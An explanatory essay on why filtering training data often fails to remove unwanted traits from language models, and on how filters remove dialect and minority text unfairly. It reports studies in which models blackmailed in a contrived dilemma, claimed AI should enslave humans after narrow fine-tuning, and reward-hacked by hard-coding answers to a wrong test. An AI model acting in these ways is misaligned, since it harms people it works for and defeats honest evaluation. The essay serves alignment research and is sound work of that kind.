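Suppose a nursing home has decided which of its carers' acts were cruel, and a developer deletes every recording of those acts. The data still includes the same carers' other shifts, in which they rush the residents, talk over them and sigh when somebody drops a cup. A system trained on the remaining recordings might still snatch the spoon from a slow eater, because people who behave this way probably would.

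Filtering relies on the assumption that a trait comes from the examples that display it. If that is false, even a perfect filter may leave the trait in place. Researchers have tested the assumption on language models, but mostly with training text that other models wrote, so the results may not hold for records of human conduct.

### Three traits that survived filtering

Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of two Gemini models, gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compared them with the finished models. Both scored about the same on tests of safety and alignment. This makes Gemini's SFT data an obvious place to filter out unwanted traits, though the company doesn't extend the finding to other developers' models.

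Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), from a team that includes Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reports that such filters often work surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and some other models lacked. One was negative emotion when a user repeatedly told Gemini that it was wrong. Another was date confusion, in which Gemini doubted that the year was really 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. The third was blackmail in a modified version of a fictional dilemma, which the team calls highly contrived. They listed seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

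| Explanation | Why the trait would survive |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the model generalizes from them |
| Subliminal learning | Text from a related model passes on the trait even when its content has nothing to do with it |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts whatever it learned about Gemini in pretraining |
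| Persona from SFT | The remaining responses fit an assistant that would also have the trait |
| Gaps in the prompts | No remaining example covers the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Skewed prompts | Some prompts, such as trick questions, encourage the trait however good the responses are |
| Fixed in pretraining | The trait would appear after any SFT |

To narrow the list, the team took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Olmo 3 had shown none of the three traits. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, each time with responses from a different source. Date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the team used Olmo's original responses, which came from two other models. The prompts and the pretrained model were the same,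 so the responses must have made the difference. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had written the responses, so it probably has another cause.

The team then looked for the responses that caused the traits. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's in those cases alone removed the date confusion, but dropping the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts that led to role-play. Conversely, using Gemini's responses to just these prompts and Olmo's to all the others was enough to produce the trait.

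Replacing bad examples may work better than deleting them because the replacements show the model what to do instead. If a developer deletes every approach to a stop sign from a self-driving car's training data, the car has to act at stop signs as it does at similar places, such as quiet intersections where drivers only slow down. Replacing those approaches with full stops teaches the car to stop. This may also be why Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than filtering out bad ones.

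The blackmail result is less certain than the one for date confusion. Nearly every change the team made to the mixture affected blackmail, including using Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts. Olmo probably doesn't blackmail anyone because it rarely notices the opportunity. But Gemini trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than other versions did, and when it noticed, it was the least likely to blackmail.

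### Mild examples and personas

The simplest explanation is that filters catch flagrant examples and miss faint ones. Suppose a collection of a million office emails contains 1,000 outright lies and 200,000 small ones, such as "Sorry, I only just saw this". If an outright lie pushes a model toward dishonesty 50 times as strongly as a small one, the outright lies account for only a fifth of the total push, and a filter that removed all of them would leave the other four fifths. Removing the small lies too would mean discarding about a fifth of the emails. Influence doesn't simply add up like this in a real model, but faint examples are at least as common in human records as in text from models, so this explanation readily applies to human records too.

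When a Google DeepMind team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. One would expect this if many responses each contributed a little, but a persona that builds up gradually from all the responses would produce the same curve.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tested filters on seven behaviors of Olmo 3, including refusing harmful requests, using bold type, leaning liberal and telling people that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples, training only a small set of additional parameters. They then scored every example for its likely contribution to each behavior, removed the top 10 or 25 percent and trained again. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random.

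Removing targeted examples rarely reduced a trait more than removing random ones, except for refusal. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 50 times as many examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training text, and the resulting model used bold just as often.

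Faint examples seem unlikely to explain all of this, because most of the behaviors also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on programming problems. They suspect that Olmo learned an assistant persona with these habits before SFT, from training that included similar conversations, and that any assistant-like data brings the persona out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version without that earlier training. Some traits do depend on the examples that display them. Refusal did not appear after training on programming problems alone, but returned when they added back the examples most associated with it.

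The persona explanation could apply to human records, since people's traits also occur together. A model pretrained on many descriptions of callous people may associate a curt manner with cruelty, so training it on curt carers could make it cruel as well as curt. No experiment here tested that. Both studies also filtered only fine-tuning data. If pretraining has already created the persona, their failures are a reason to filter pretraining data rather than give up on filtering.

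### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow flaw can also cause bad behavior that appears nowhere in the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

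It also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. On one set of these questions it did so 20 percent of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The figure rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A filter for cruelty would not have prevented it, because code that lacks a security check contains nothing cruel.

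Betley and colleagues trained three control models: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. They conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its responses alone. If so, a filter that checks responses without the requests can't distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones, since the code is identical.

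Many groups have since reproduced the basic effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

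The size of the effect is harder to establish than its existence. Most studies use a small set of questions and a language model as judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. It covered eight models and 13 training datasets, and left out test items from the same domain as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good responses showed almost no increase in misbehavior. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so a developer who relied on the overall rate could remove one kind of misbehavior and not notice that another had grown.

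Training on a few good examples may also be a less reliable way to remove misalignment than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

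Little of the evidence comes from human records. Betley and colleagues note that most of the datasets that produce emergent misalignment were at least partly written by language models. They cite one study that used incorrect data from people and also found broad misalignment, but it was closely tied to incoherent answers, so part of the effect may have been a loss of ability. The datasets that produce emergent misalignment are also unusually uniform. A person's record mixes careful and careless work, so it is weaker evidence that its author means harm.

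### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from one model to another through text that has no visible connection to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, kept 10,000 lists, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Training on lists from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect.

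Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code, then removed every list it produced that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining lists still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers.

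In another experiment, closer to ordinary practice, the same teacher solved school mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning. The researchers removed wrong answers and anything that a language model rated even slightly misaligned, which eliminated 56 percent of the solutions. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers, including some that recommended murder, about 8 percent of the time.

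Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the case in which teacher and student start with identical parameters. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step on any task, which changes its parameters by Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the student's training prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters change by

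Δ_S = α Jᵀ J Δ_T

where α is a positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = α |J Δ_T|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and except in rare cases it moves partly in the same direction. To a first approximation, the student gets better at whatever the teacher's step trained, including writing insecure code. The prompts affect the result only through J, so they can be about anything. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs also differ for other reasons, and the argument no longer holds.

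This matches the experiments. Preferences passed between copies of the same model, and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, but not reliably between other pairs of models. Showing a model the number lists in its prompt, without training on them, had no effect, which is further evidence that the lists contain no hidden message about owls. But the proof covers only one small training step and doesn't predict which traits will pass on after full training.

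Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain how date confusion and blackmail passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, because the two models have different starting parameters.

It also gives no reason to distrust records of human conduct, because a person shares no starting parameters with a model. But the risk applies again when a developer uses a model to clean up those records. If a misaligned model rewrote spiteful forum replies as polite ones, a related model trained on them could pick up the misalignment from text that looks decent. Using an unrelated model should reduce this risk.

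### Honest answers, dishonest reasoning

A filter that judges outcomes correctly can also keep the thinking that leads to misconduct. Azarbal and colleagues showed this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), which studied reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, but a model can cheat by adding a special rule that produces the wrong answer the test expects.

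The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 percent of the time. They generated ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and checked the results with a language model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they kept the instruction in the training examples, it cheated less.

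The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent pointed out that one was wrong. With the instruction deleted, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, which removes the instruction after training rather than before.

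Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before this training. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The effect therefore isn't purely subliminal, although subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini. The study covers one kind of task and didn't train models on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have tested the explanation most directly. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why current commercial models cheat.

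Something similar could happen with human text. Suppose a company keeps only honest expense claims and the emails about them. In one email, an employee works out how to pad a hotel bill, then gives up the idea because an audit is due. A filter that checks claims would keep both the claim and the email, so a model's training data would include someone treating padding as a natural option. Video of a driver stopping at a sign raises less concern, since it doesn't record whether the driver thought about rolling through.

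Removing all text about temptation would remove too much. Tice and colleagues' good examples often included a temptation but also gave reasons to resist it, whereas much of the reasoning in Azarbal and colleagues' examples was simply aimed at passing the tests. A filter for reasoning would have to distinguish between these two kinds.

### What better filters achieve

When a trait does come from identifiable examples, a good filter can remove it. Before testing Olmo's ordinary habits, Rosser and Lee tried their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it rated most suspicious. The researchers then trained a model on the rest and asked it eight questions 100 times each.

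| How examples were chosen for removal | Risky examples left | Harmless examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Estimated influence on training | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's internal activity | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier that reads internal activity | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.7% |
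| Language model that reads each example | 163 | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The best filter missed 163 risky examples, but they did no measurable harm, so a filter doesn't have to be perfect if the flaw is distinct and the rest of the data is clean. The harm also depends on more than the number of bad examples left. The method based on internal activity left more of them than the one based on estimated influence, but the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers.

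Developers rarely know before training which data will cause failures such as deception and sycophancy. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can predict this in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure. A forecaster receives a description of the model, the dataset and the failure, and estimates the probability that training will make the failure meaningfully more common.

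They scored forecasters mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when Chen and colleagues asked them directly. Models that predicted the effects of their own training scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers did better by splitting the problem into four parts:

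- how often this kind of failure increased in other training runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes toward it
- how broadly the dataset pushes toward misbehavior in general
- how often the model already fails before training

One language model explores the dataset and reports on its harmful patterns, and another rates the report on the two questions about the data. A simple statistical model then combines all four numbers. This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 on unseen datasets and on models stronger than any it had learned from. That is a large improvement, but it would still rank about one pair in five incorrectly.

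Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to filter 1,000 examples that had passed OpenAI's content checks, and trained four models on the remainder. The examples came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that language models wrote. On multiple-choice questions, training on the forecast-filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models, although filtering with an ordinary classifier did equally well in one. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, so part of the benefit may be due to chance.

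The benefit was also unclear in longer conversations. Chen and colleagues audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool that automatically probes a model and scores its conduct. Training raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with their filter, 0.12 with the ordinary classifier and 0.13 with no filter, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether their filter was better than none. Training after deleting half of the examples at random raised the score by 0.21, which suggests that shrinking a small dataset can itself be harmful. The benefit may not have extended to conversations because the forecaster was trained to predict multiple-choice results, or because it scores whole datasets while a filter has to score single examples. A forecaster trained on small fine-tuning datasets is also unlikely to work unchanged on a vast archive of human behavior.

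Another approach is to wait until a fault appears and then trace it back to the data. In *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026), Ai2 describes work by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Goodfire examined a stage of Olmo 3's training that uses pairs of responses, one marked preferred and the other rejected. This stage improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction.

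Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested targeted changes meant to reduce this compliance while keeping Olmo's gains in ability. According to Chen and colleagues, Goodfire's method uses signals from inside the model to shape what the model learns from the pairs, so the method can change the effect of an example without deleting it.

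The method also found changes that nobody had thought to test for. Training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but a developer could use the same method to find a form of contempt or deceit that no written standard mentions.

Pairs also make some faults easy to repair. If the labels are reversed, a developer can swap them, which gives the model an example of the right conduct in the same situation, much as Olmo's responses did for Gemini. Records of human conduct rarely come in pairs. A recording of a carer snatching a spoon doesn't include a version in which the carer waits, so someone would have to find or create one.

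## Whose conduct filters wrongly remove

Suppose a nursing home tries to remove cruelty from its recordings with a program that flags raised voices. The program would flag carers who shout in anger, but also carers who shout so that deaf residents can hear them. A system trained on the remaining recordings would have few examples of how to treat deaf people kindly.

The earlier arithmetic on filters assumed the same false-positive rate for all good examples. Real filters often make more mistakes about some people than others, so trying to remove bad examples can create a bias that was not in the original data.

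### How unequal errors add up

If one group of people supplies 100,000 of 1,000,000 harmless examples, and a filter wrongly removes 15 percent of that group's examples and 5 percent of everyone else's, the group loses 15,000 examples and everyone else loses 45,000. The group then accounts for a quarter of the wrongly removed examples, although it supplied only a tenth of the harmless ones. Its share of the remaining examples falls to about 9 percent (85,000 of 940,000).

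Developers often apply several filters in a row, for instance for language, quality and toxicity, so the loss of one percentage point can grow. If each filter has these error rates and errs independently of the others, it multiplies the ratio of the group's examples to everyone else's by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89.

| Filters applied | Group's examples left | Others' examples left | Group's share |
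|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 85,000 | 855,000 | 9.0% |
| 3 | 61,000 | 772,000 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 44,000 | 696,000 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 539,000 | 3.5% |

Filters that tend to make the same mistakes compound less than this, and running one filter twice removes nothing new.

### Labelers and dialect

Many toxicity filters learn from text that people have labeled, so they also learn the labelers' misunderstandings. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labeled for offensive or abusive language. A separate program used each tweet's words to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use, or in "white-aligned" English. In both collections, tweets in African American English were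 more likely to be labeled offensive or abusive.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that labelers had not marked as offensive, the first classified 46 percent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly classified tweets as abusive at rates of 26 and 4.5 percent, respectively. The first also classified 8 percent of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1 percent of those in African American English. A filter built on the first classifier would therefore remove a larger share of the harmless text in African American English and keep a larger share of the abusive text in white-aligned English.

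Overall accuracy hid this problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94 percent of the tweets in African American English and 88 percent of those in white-aligned English, probably because labelers had marked most of the African American English tweets as offensive, leaving few harmless ones to get wrong. These figures were also measured against the labelers' judgments, so if labelers had misread harmless tweets as offensive, the true false-positive rate was even higher.

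Perspective API, the tool that Gehman and colleagues used to measure toxicity, showed a similar bias. It scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6 percent toxic and an equivalent in African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday", as 95 percent toxic. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they examined in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

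### What detoxified models lose

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how such biases affect a language model by applying four detoxification methods to GPT-2. One method trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer or select its output. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. Higher perplexity means that a model predicts a text less well.

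The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on harmless tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Strengthening one method raised this ratio to almost 400. Another method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The ratio of 400 is an extreme case, but people noticed the difference too. Crowdworkers who compared the detoxified models' continuations of tweets with the original model's rated the detoxified models worse on topic, fluency and style when the opening was in African American English. A developer could therefore make a model politer on average while making it less useful to people who speak this dialect.

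### The C4 blocklist and the GPT-3 quality filter

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined a filter applied before pretraining, in the creation of C4, a collection of 365 million web documents that developers have used to train several large models. C4's creators discarded every document that contained any word on a blocklist, which was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

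The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. If 10 percent of the documents were in African American English and the rest were in white-aligned English, this filter alone would reduce the African American English share to about 6.4 percent.

Many of these removals were mistakes. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 percent belonged to largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample of these, Dodge and colleagues judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless.

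A filter can disadvantage people even without a list of bad words. The developers of GPT-3 trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from random web pages, and used it to select "high-quality" text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher.

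Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did quadrupling the number of students. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The scores also did not track truth, since articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Opinion pieces that used words such as "I" or "you" scored five points lower than similar pieces without them. A first-person account of mistreatment might lose points for the same reason.

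### Confusing victims with abusers

Someone who complains about abuse often has to repeat it. A resident might write, "She called me a useless old cow and snatched my spoon." Suppose the insult appears in 1,000 abusive messages and in 100 complaints that quote it. A classifier that relies on the insult alone would give any message containing it a 91 percent probability of being abusive. It would therefore classify all 1,100 messages as abusive, including the 100 complaints.

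People who are often abused have more reason to quote and condemn abuse, so these mistakes mostly affect them. Xu and colleagues explain that because many toxic comments attack minorities, a classifier also learns to associate names for these groups, such as "gay", with toxicity, whoever uses them. Some groups have also reclaimed slurs as terms of solidarity.

Removing complaints and condemnations is particularly harmful when the purpose is to teach a model values. People who lie still condemn lying, so a filter that deletes the condemnation along with the lie removes the evidence that the lie was wrong.

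Sometimes even a careful reading of a message does not show whether it is harmful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat. An adult stranger might send it to isolate the child, or an older sibling might send it to protect a surprise. The words are identical, so a filter would need information about who sent the message.

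### Do language models judge more fairly?

A language model can take a whole sentence into account, so it should be better than a word list at distinguishing abuse from a complaint about it. Sabadin and colleagues tested this with sentences written for the purpose. Some expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for instance because they quoted it to condemn it. The table shows the results in English. The last three systems are guard models, language models trained to judge whether text is harmful.

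| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% |

The larger Qwen3Guard clearly improved on the older methods in both columns, though it still flagged a quarter of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard missed almost no hate speech but flagged more harmless sentences than the word list did. These models are meant to screen requests to chatbots, which is not quite the same task as detecting hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behavior, although they tested none of its products.

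The probability that a guard model ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the larger models, averaged over nine of the eleven languages tested. In the other two, Arabic and Hindi written in Latin script, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, close to guessing. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages was therefore wider for the larger models.

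*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web text. Thirteen gave lower scores, on average, to text in African American English than to text in white mainstream English, which makes them more likely to remove the African American English text. Six of the 16 relied on language models' judgments, either directly or through a classifier trained on them, and at least five of those six showed the same disparity, so using language models has not eliminated it. The paper compared average scores, not removal rates, so its results do not show whether the gap is smaller than the one in C4.

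Part of this gap may come from how researchers identify the dialect. Deas and colleagues, like Dodge and colleagues, used a program developed on tweets. When native speakers of the dialect checked C4 documents that the program had labeled as the dialect with high confidence, they found features of it in fewer than a third of them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a quality filter should probably remove.

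Older classifiers also remain biased. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used one scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Ghimire points out that this difference leads to exclusion once a developer chooses a threshold.

### Women in DALL·E 2's training data

Filtering can change how often a model depicts a group even if no rule mentions that group. When OpenAI asked its unfiltered image model for "a ceo", the model produced more images of men than of women. After filters removed sexual and violent images from the training data, the model produced images almost exclusively of men. OpenAI suggested this may have happened because the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often and because the classifiers themselves were biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later pointed to the same two problems.

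OpenAI measured the effect by counting words in the images' captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and "man" by 6 percent. This lowers the ratio of "woman" to "man" by about 9 percent, much less than the change in the CEO images would suggest. Either the loss was greater in some contexts than in others, or the model amplified it.

To calculate the weights that corrected this imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability q that an image came from the unfiltered dataset instead of the filtered one. It then gave the image a weight of

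q / (1 − q)

An image with a q of 0.8 is four times as common in the unfiltered data, so it counts four times. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would learn which broad kinds of image had become rarer without reproducing the filter's exact rule. With the new weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" each differed from the unfiltered data by only about 1 percent. A model fine-tuned with these weights also behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data on the examples where OpenAI had noticed a bias.

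Reweighting restores how often a group appears, but not the examples the filter removed. In the nursing home, giving more weight to the remaining recordings of deaf residents would not teach a system when to raise its voice. Reweighting also keeps any bias that was in the original data, so the corrected model would probably still show more male than female CEOs.

Text filters can affect women and men differently too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages that mentioned people whose gender and origin they could look up. One common blocklist removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. A quality filter similar to GPT-3's removed more mentions of Western men (45 percent) than of Western women (33 percent). Some of the blocklist's effect was intentional, since the filters for harmful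 content removed pornographic actors more than any other occupation among Western women.

### Context, labelers and audits

Giving labelers context can prevent some errors before anyone trains a filter. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgments for each. Some workers saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1 for whether a tweet was offensive to anyone, tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 without context and 0.44 with either kind. Workers may have given lower ratings partly to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment did not test a filter trained on the new labels.

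Another remedy is to recruit labelers from the group concerned, which can reduce misreadings but does not settle what a filter should remove. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and others in which labelers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In Sabadin and colleagues' own test, systems did reliably worse than individual native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. But people from the same group can disagree. Deas and colleagues' three annotators, all speakers of African American English, largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, but hardly at all on whether it reinforced a stereotype.

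Developers can also audit what a filter removes, as Dodge and colleagues did when they sorted discarded documents by topic and compared removal rates between dialects. Such audits can be quick, since OpenAI's word counts covered hundreds of millions of captions and took only a few minutes.

However, an audit needs enough examples from each group. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system has a 10 percent error rate for each of ten groups, a test with 100 examples per group will still show an average gap of about nine percentage points between the best and worst results. A test needs about 200 examples per group to reliably detect one group with a 20 percent error rate, and about 800 if that group's error rate is 15 percent.

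Auditors also have to check what a filter misses. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 77 percent of the hateful sentences in Hindi written in Latin script, so Hindi speakers would have had little protection. Counting only wrongly flagged sentences could make the filter look favorable to them, because it flagged fewer harmless sentences in Latin-script Hindi than in any other language.

Outside audits depend on developers disclosing their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter harmful text. Dodge and colleagues could compare C4 with and without its blocklist because the dataset's creators had published the filtering code. Outsiders could not repeat that comparison for most of the more recent models in the survey.

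## Who decides what counts as a bad example

Before a nursing home can audit its filter for cruelty, somebody has to define cruelty. Nobody at the home would defend snatching a spoon for fun. But suppose a carer locks the bedroom door of a resident with dementia at night because the resident once wandered into the road. Relatives might disagree about whether this is imprisonment or basic care.

All the methods in the earlier sections need a decision about the locked door, but it enters each of them at a different point.

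| Method | Where the decision enters | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bad examples | The labeling guide | Whether a locked door counts as abuse |
| Modeling people as imperfect | The declared bound on each person's shortfall | How far a carer who locks doors falls short |
| Labeling bad examples | The set marked undesirable | Whether this recording belongs in it |
| Written principles | The constitution | Whether safety outweighs freedom of movement |

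Some of these decisions look like technical settings. A declared bound, for example, is a number in the code, but whoever chooses it is judging a carer. Leaving the data unchanged is also a decision, because a model trained to imitate the carers would lock doors as often as they did.

### Developers

Developers can correct a bad standard quickly, and they can see risks that don't show up in a single conversation. For example, helping one person write a political message may be harmless, but a rule that allows such help could let somebody manipulate voters on a large scale.

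OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes its standard. Anyone who works there can comment or propose a change, and dozens of employees have written parts of the text. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other departments give input, and a broad group of them approves the final version. Users and developers can override the Spec's defaults, such as the model's tone, but not its hard rules, which mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking.

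Anthropic's constitution is the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Askell and colleagues aim to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. People outside the company contributed to the text, and anyone may reuse it without permission. It covers the models Anthropic offers to the public, but some specialized models do not fully fit it.

Outsiders can read a published standard and object to it, but it describes only what the company wants. OpenAI says its Model Spec is not a complete account of its training or every internal policy. A reader can learn from it that OpenAI values honesty, but not which conversations its labelers would mark as dishonest.

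The main weakness of letting developers decide is that they have their own interests, and outsiders who disagree can criticize the decision but have no vote in it. One of the three goals in the Model Spec's preamble, as OpenAI described it in March 2026, is to maintain the company's "license to operate". That goal is sensible for a business, but it could lead OpenAI to choose a less controversial standard over a better one.

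Control can also rest with one person. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's language model. Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Some of the changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led Grok to praise Hitler. These changes didn't require altering the training data, but someone who can order a new system prompt can presumably also order a new labeling guide.

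### Labelers

People still have to apply a written standard. Developers usually have several labelers judge each example and keep the majority's answer, which treats disagreement as error. Some disagreement is error, as when a tired labeler misses a joke, and clearer instructions or another opinion can correct it. But people who understand a remark may disagree about whether it is insulting.

Suppose one labeler in ten belongs to a group that a remark demeans, and that all the labelers in that group find it toxic while nobody else does. If five randomly chosen labelers judge the remark, a majority will call it toxic less than 1 percent of the time. The dataset would almost always record it as harmless, although everyone in the group it demeans disagrees.

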